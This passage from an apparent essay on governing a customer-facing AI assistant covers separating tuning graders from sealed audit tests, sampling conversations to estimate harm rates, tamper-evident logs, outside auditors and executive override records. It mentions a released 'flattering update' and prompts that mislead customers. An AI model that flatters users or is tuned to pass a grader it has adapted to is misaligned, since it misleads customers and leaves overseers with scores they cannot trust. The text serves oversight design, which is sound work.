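Now suppose a large developer runs the assistant and handles all 100,000 monthly conversations. It has enough people to give each function that needs strict separation to a different team. The optimization team holds the tuning cases and the tuning grader. The compliance department holds the standard, the audit grader and 2,400 sealed cases. Claims managers use the random sample to estimate harm and set the monitor's threshold based on that estimate. A security team keeps the logs and sends fingerprints of them to an outside witness every day.

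The board, not the optimization team, appoints an outside auditor for one fixed, nonrenewable term. The auditor brings its own software and a third vendor's model, and keeps a set of cases that it uses only once a year. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a similar safeguard in machine-learning competitions, where organizers score entries repeatedly on one hidden test, then judge the best of them on another that nobody has used. The comparison often shows that contestants had adapted to the first test.

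How many conversations a company needs to read depends on the rate of harm it wants to detect and hardly at all on its traffic. Reading 300 rules out a 1% rate at either company, although that is 6% of the small insurer's traffic and only 0.3% of the large developer's. The developer can therefore aim to rule out a lower rate. Reading 1,500 a month takes about 100 hours and can rule out a rate of 0.2%, which would still be 200 harmful conversations.

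Comparing two prompts takes much more reading. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 1.5% by the usual statistical standards, the developer would have to read about 7,700 conversations for each prompt, which would take more than 500 hours. A random sample is therefore a poor way to judge individual releases, even for a large company. The sealed test is better suited to that, and the sample can be used to look for kinds of harm that the test's designers did not think of.

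### Delay, false confidence and cost

Separation slows repairs, but much of the delay is avoidable. Wahi's largest suite took about 14 minutes for a complete round, so a sealed test of similar size need not delay a release for long. Human approval takes longer. Suppose the large developer makes 50 releases a year, each of which repairs a fault that misleads 33 customers a day, and approval takes one day. During those delays, the faults would mislead 1,650 people a year. Approval would still prevent more harm than it causes if it stopped one equally harmful fault a year that would otherwise have lasted more than 50 days. A developer whose approver never rejects anything should drop the step or find a better approver.

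A separate audit can also create false confidence. Suppose 10% of new prompts have a serious fault, and the auditor catches half of these and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a serious fault is 5.3%. If the auditor catches only a tenth of the faults, perhaps because it runs on the assistant's own model, the chance is still 9.1%. A manager who then cuts the random sample because "we have an independent audit" makes customers less safe. Every clean report should include how many deliberately planted faults the auditor caught that month and how often it flagged sound replies.

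Cost is a harder problem, because a small firm needs to read as many conversations as a large one to rule out the same rate of harm. But a 2% rate means 100 harmful conversations a month at the small insurer and 2,000 at the large developer, so the small firm can reasonably accept a less precise estimate. If it cannot spare even two days a month, it should still move the logs and the threshold out of the engineer's control, since both changes take only a few hours. A firm that cannot do even that should probably limit its assistant to tasks where mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, such as collecting receipts.

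### Who stands above both parties?

The insurer's chief executive can replace the head of compliance, cut the sample or order a release, regardless of the permission list. Putting a board above the chief executive, or a regulator above the board, leaves the same problem one level up. The extra level can still help, because people higher up usually care less about this week's score. This is less true of a chief executive whose bonus depends on the cost per conversation, so in that case the board should approve any override.

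An override should also leave a record that the person who ordered it cannot remove. The release program could block a rejected prompt until an executive signs a written reason, then add the reason to the log and send copies to the board and the outside auditor. This would not stop a determined executive, and it might not have changed OpenAI's decision to release its flattering update, which was made openly and apparently in good faith. But after 20 overrides, the board could count how many of the rejected prompts had harmed customers and decide whether the people who objected should have a veto.
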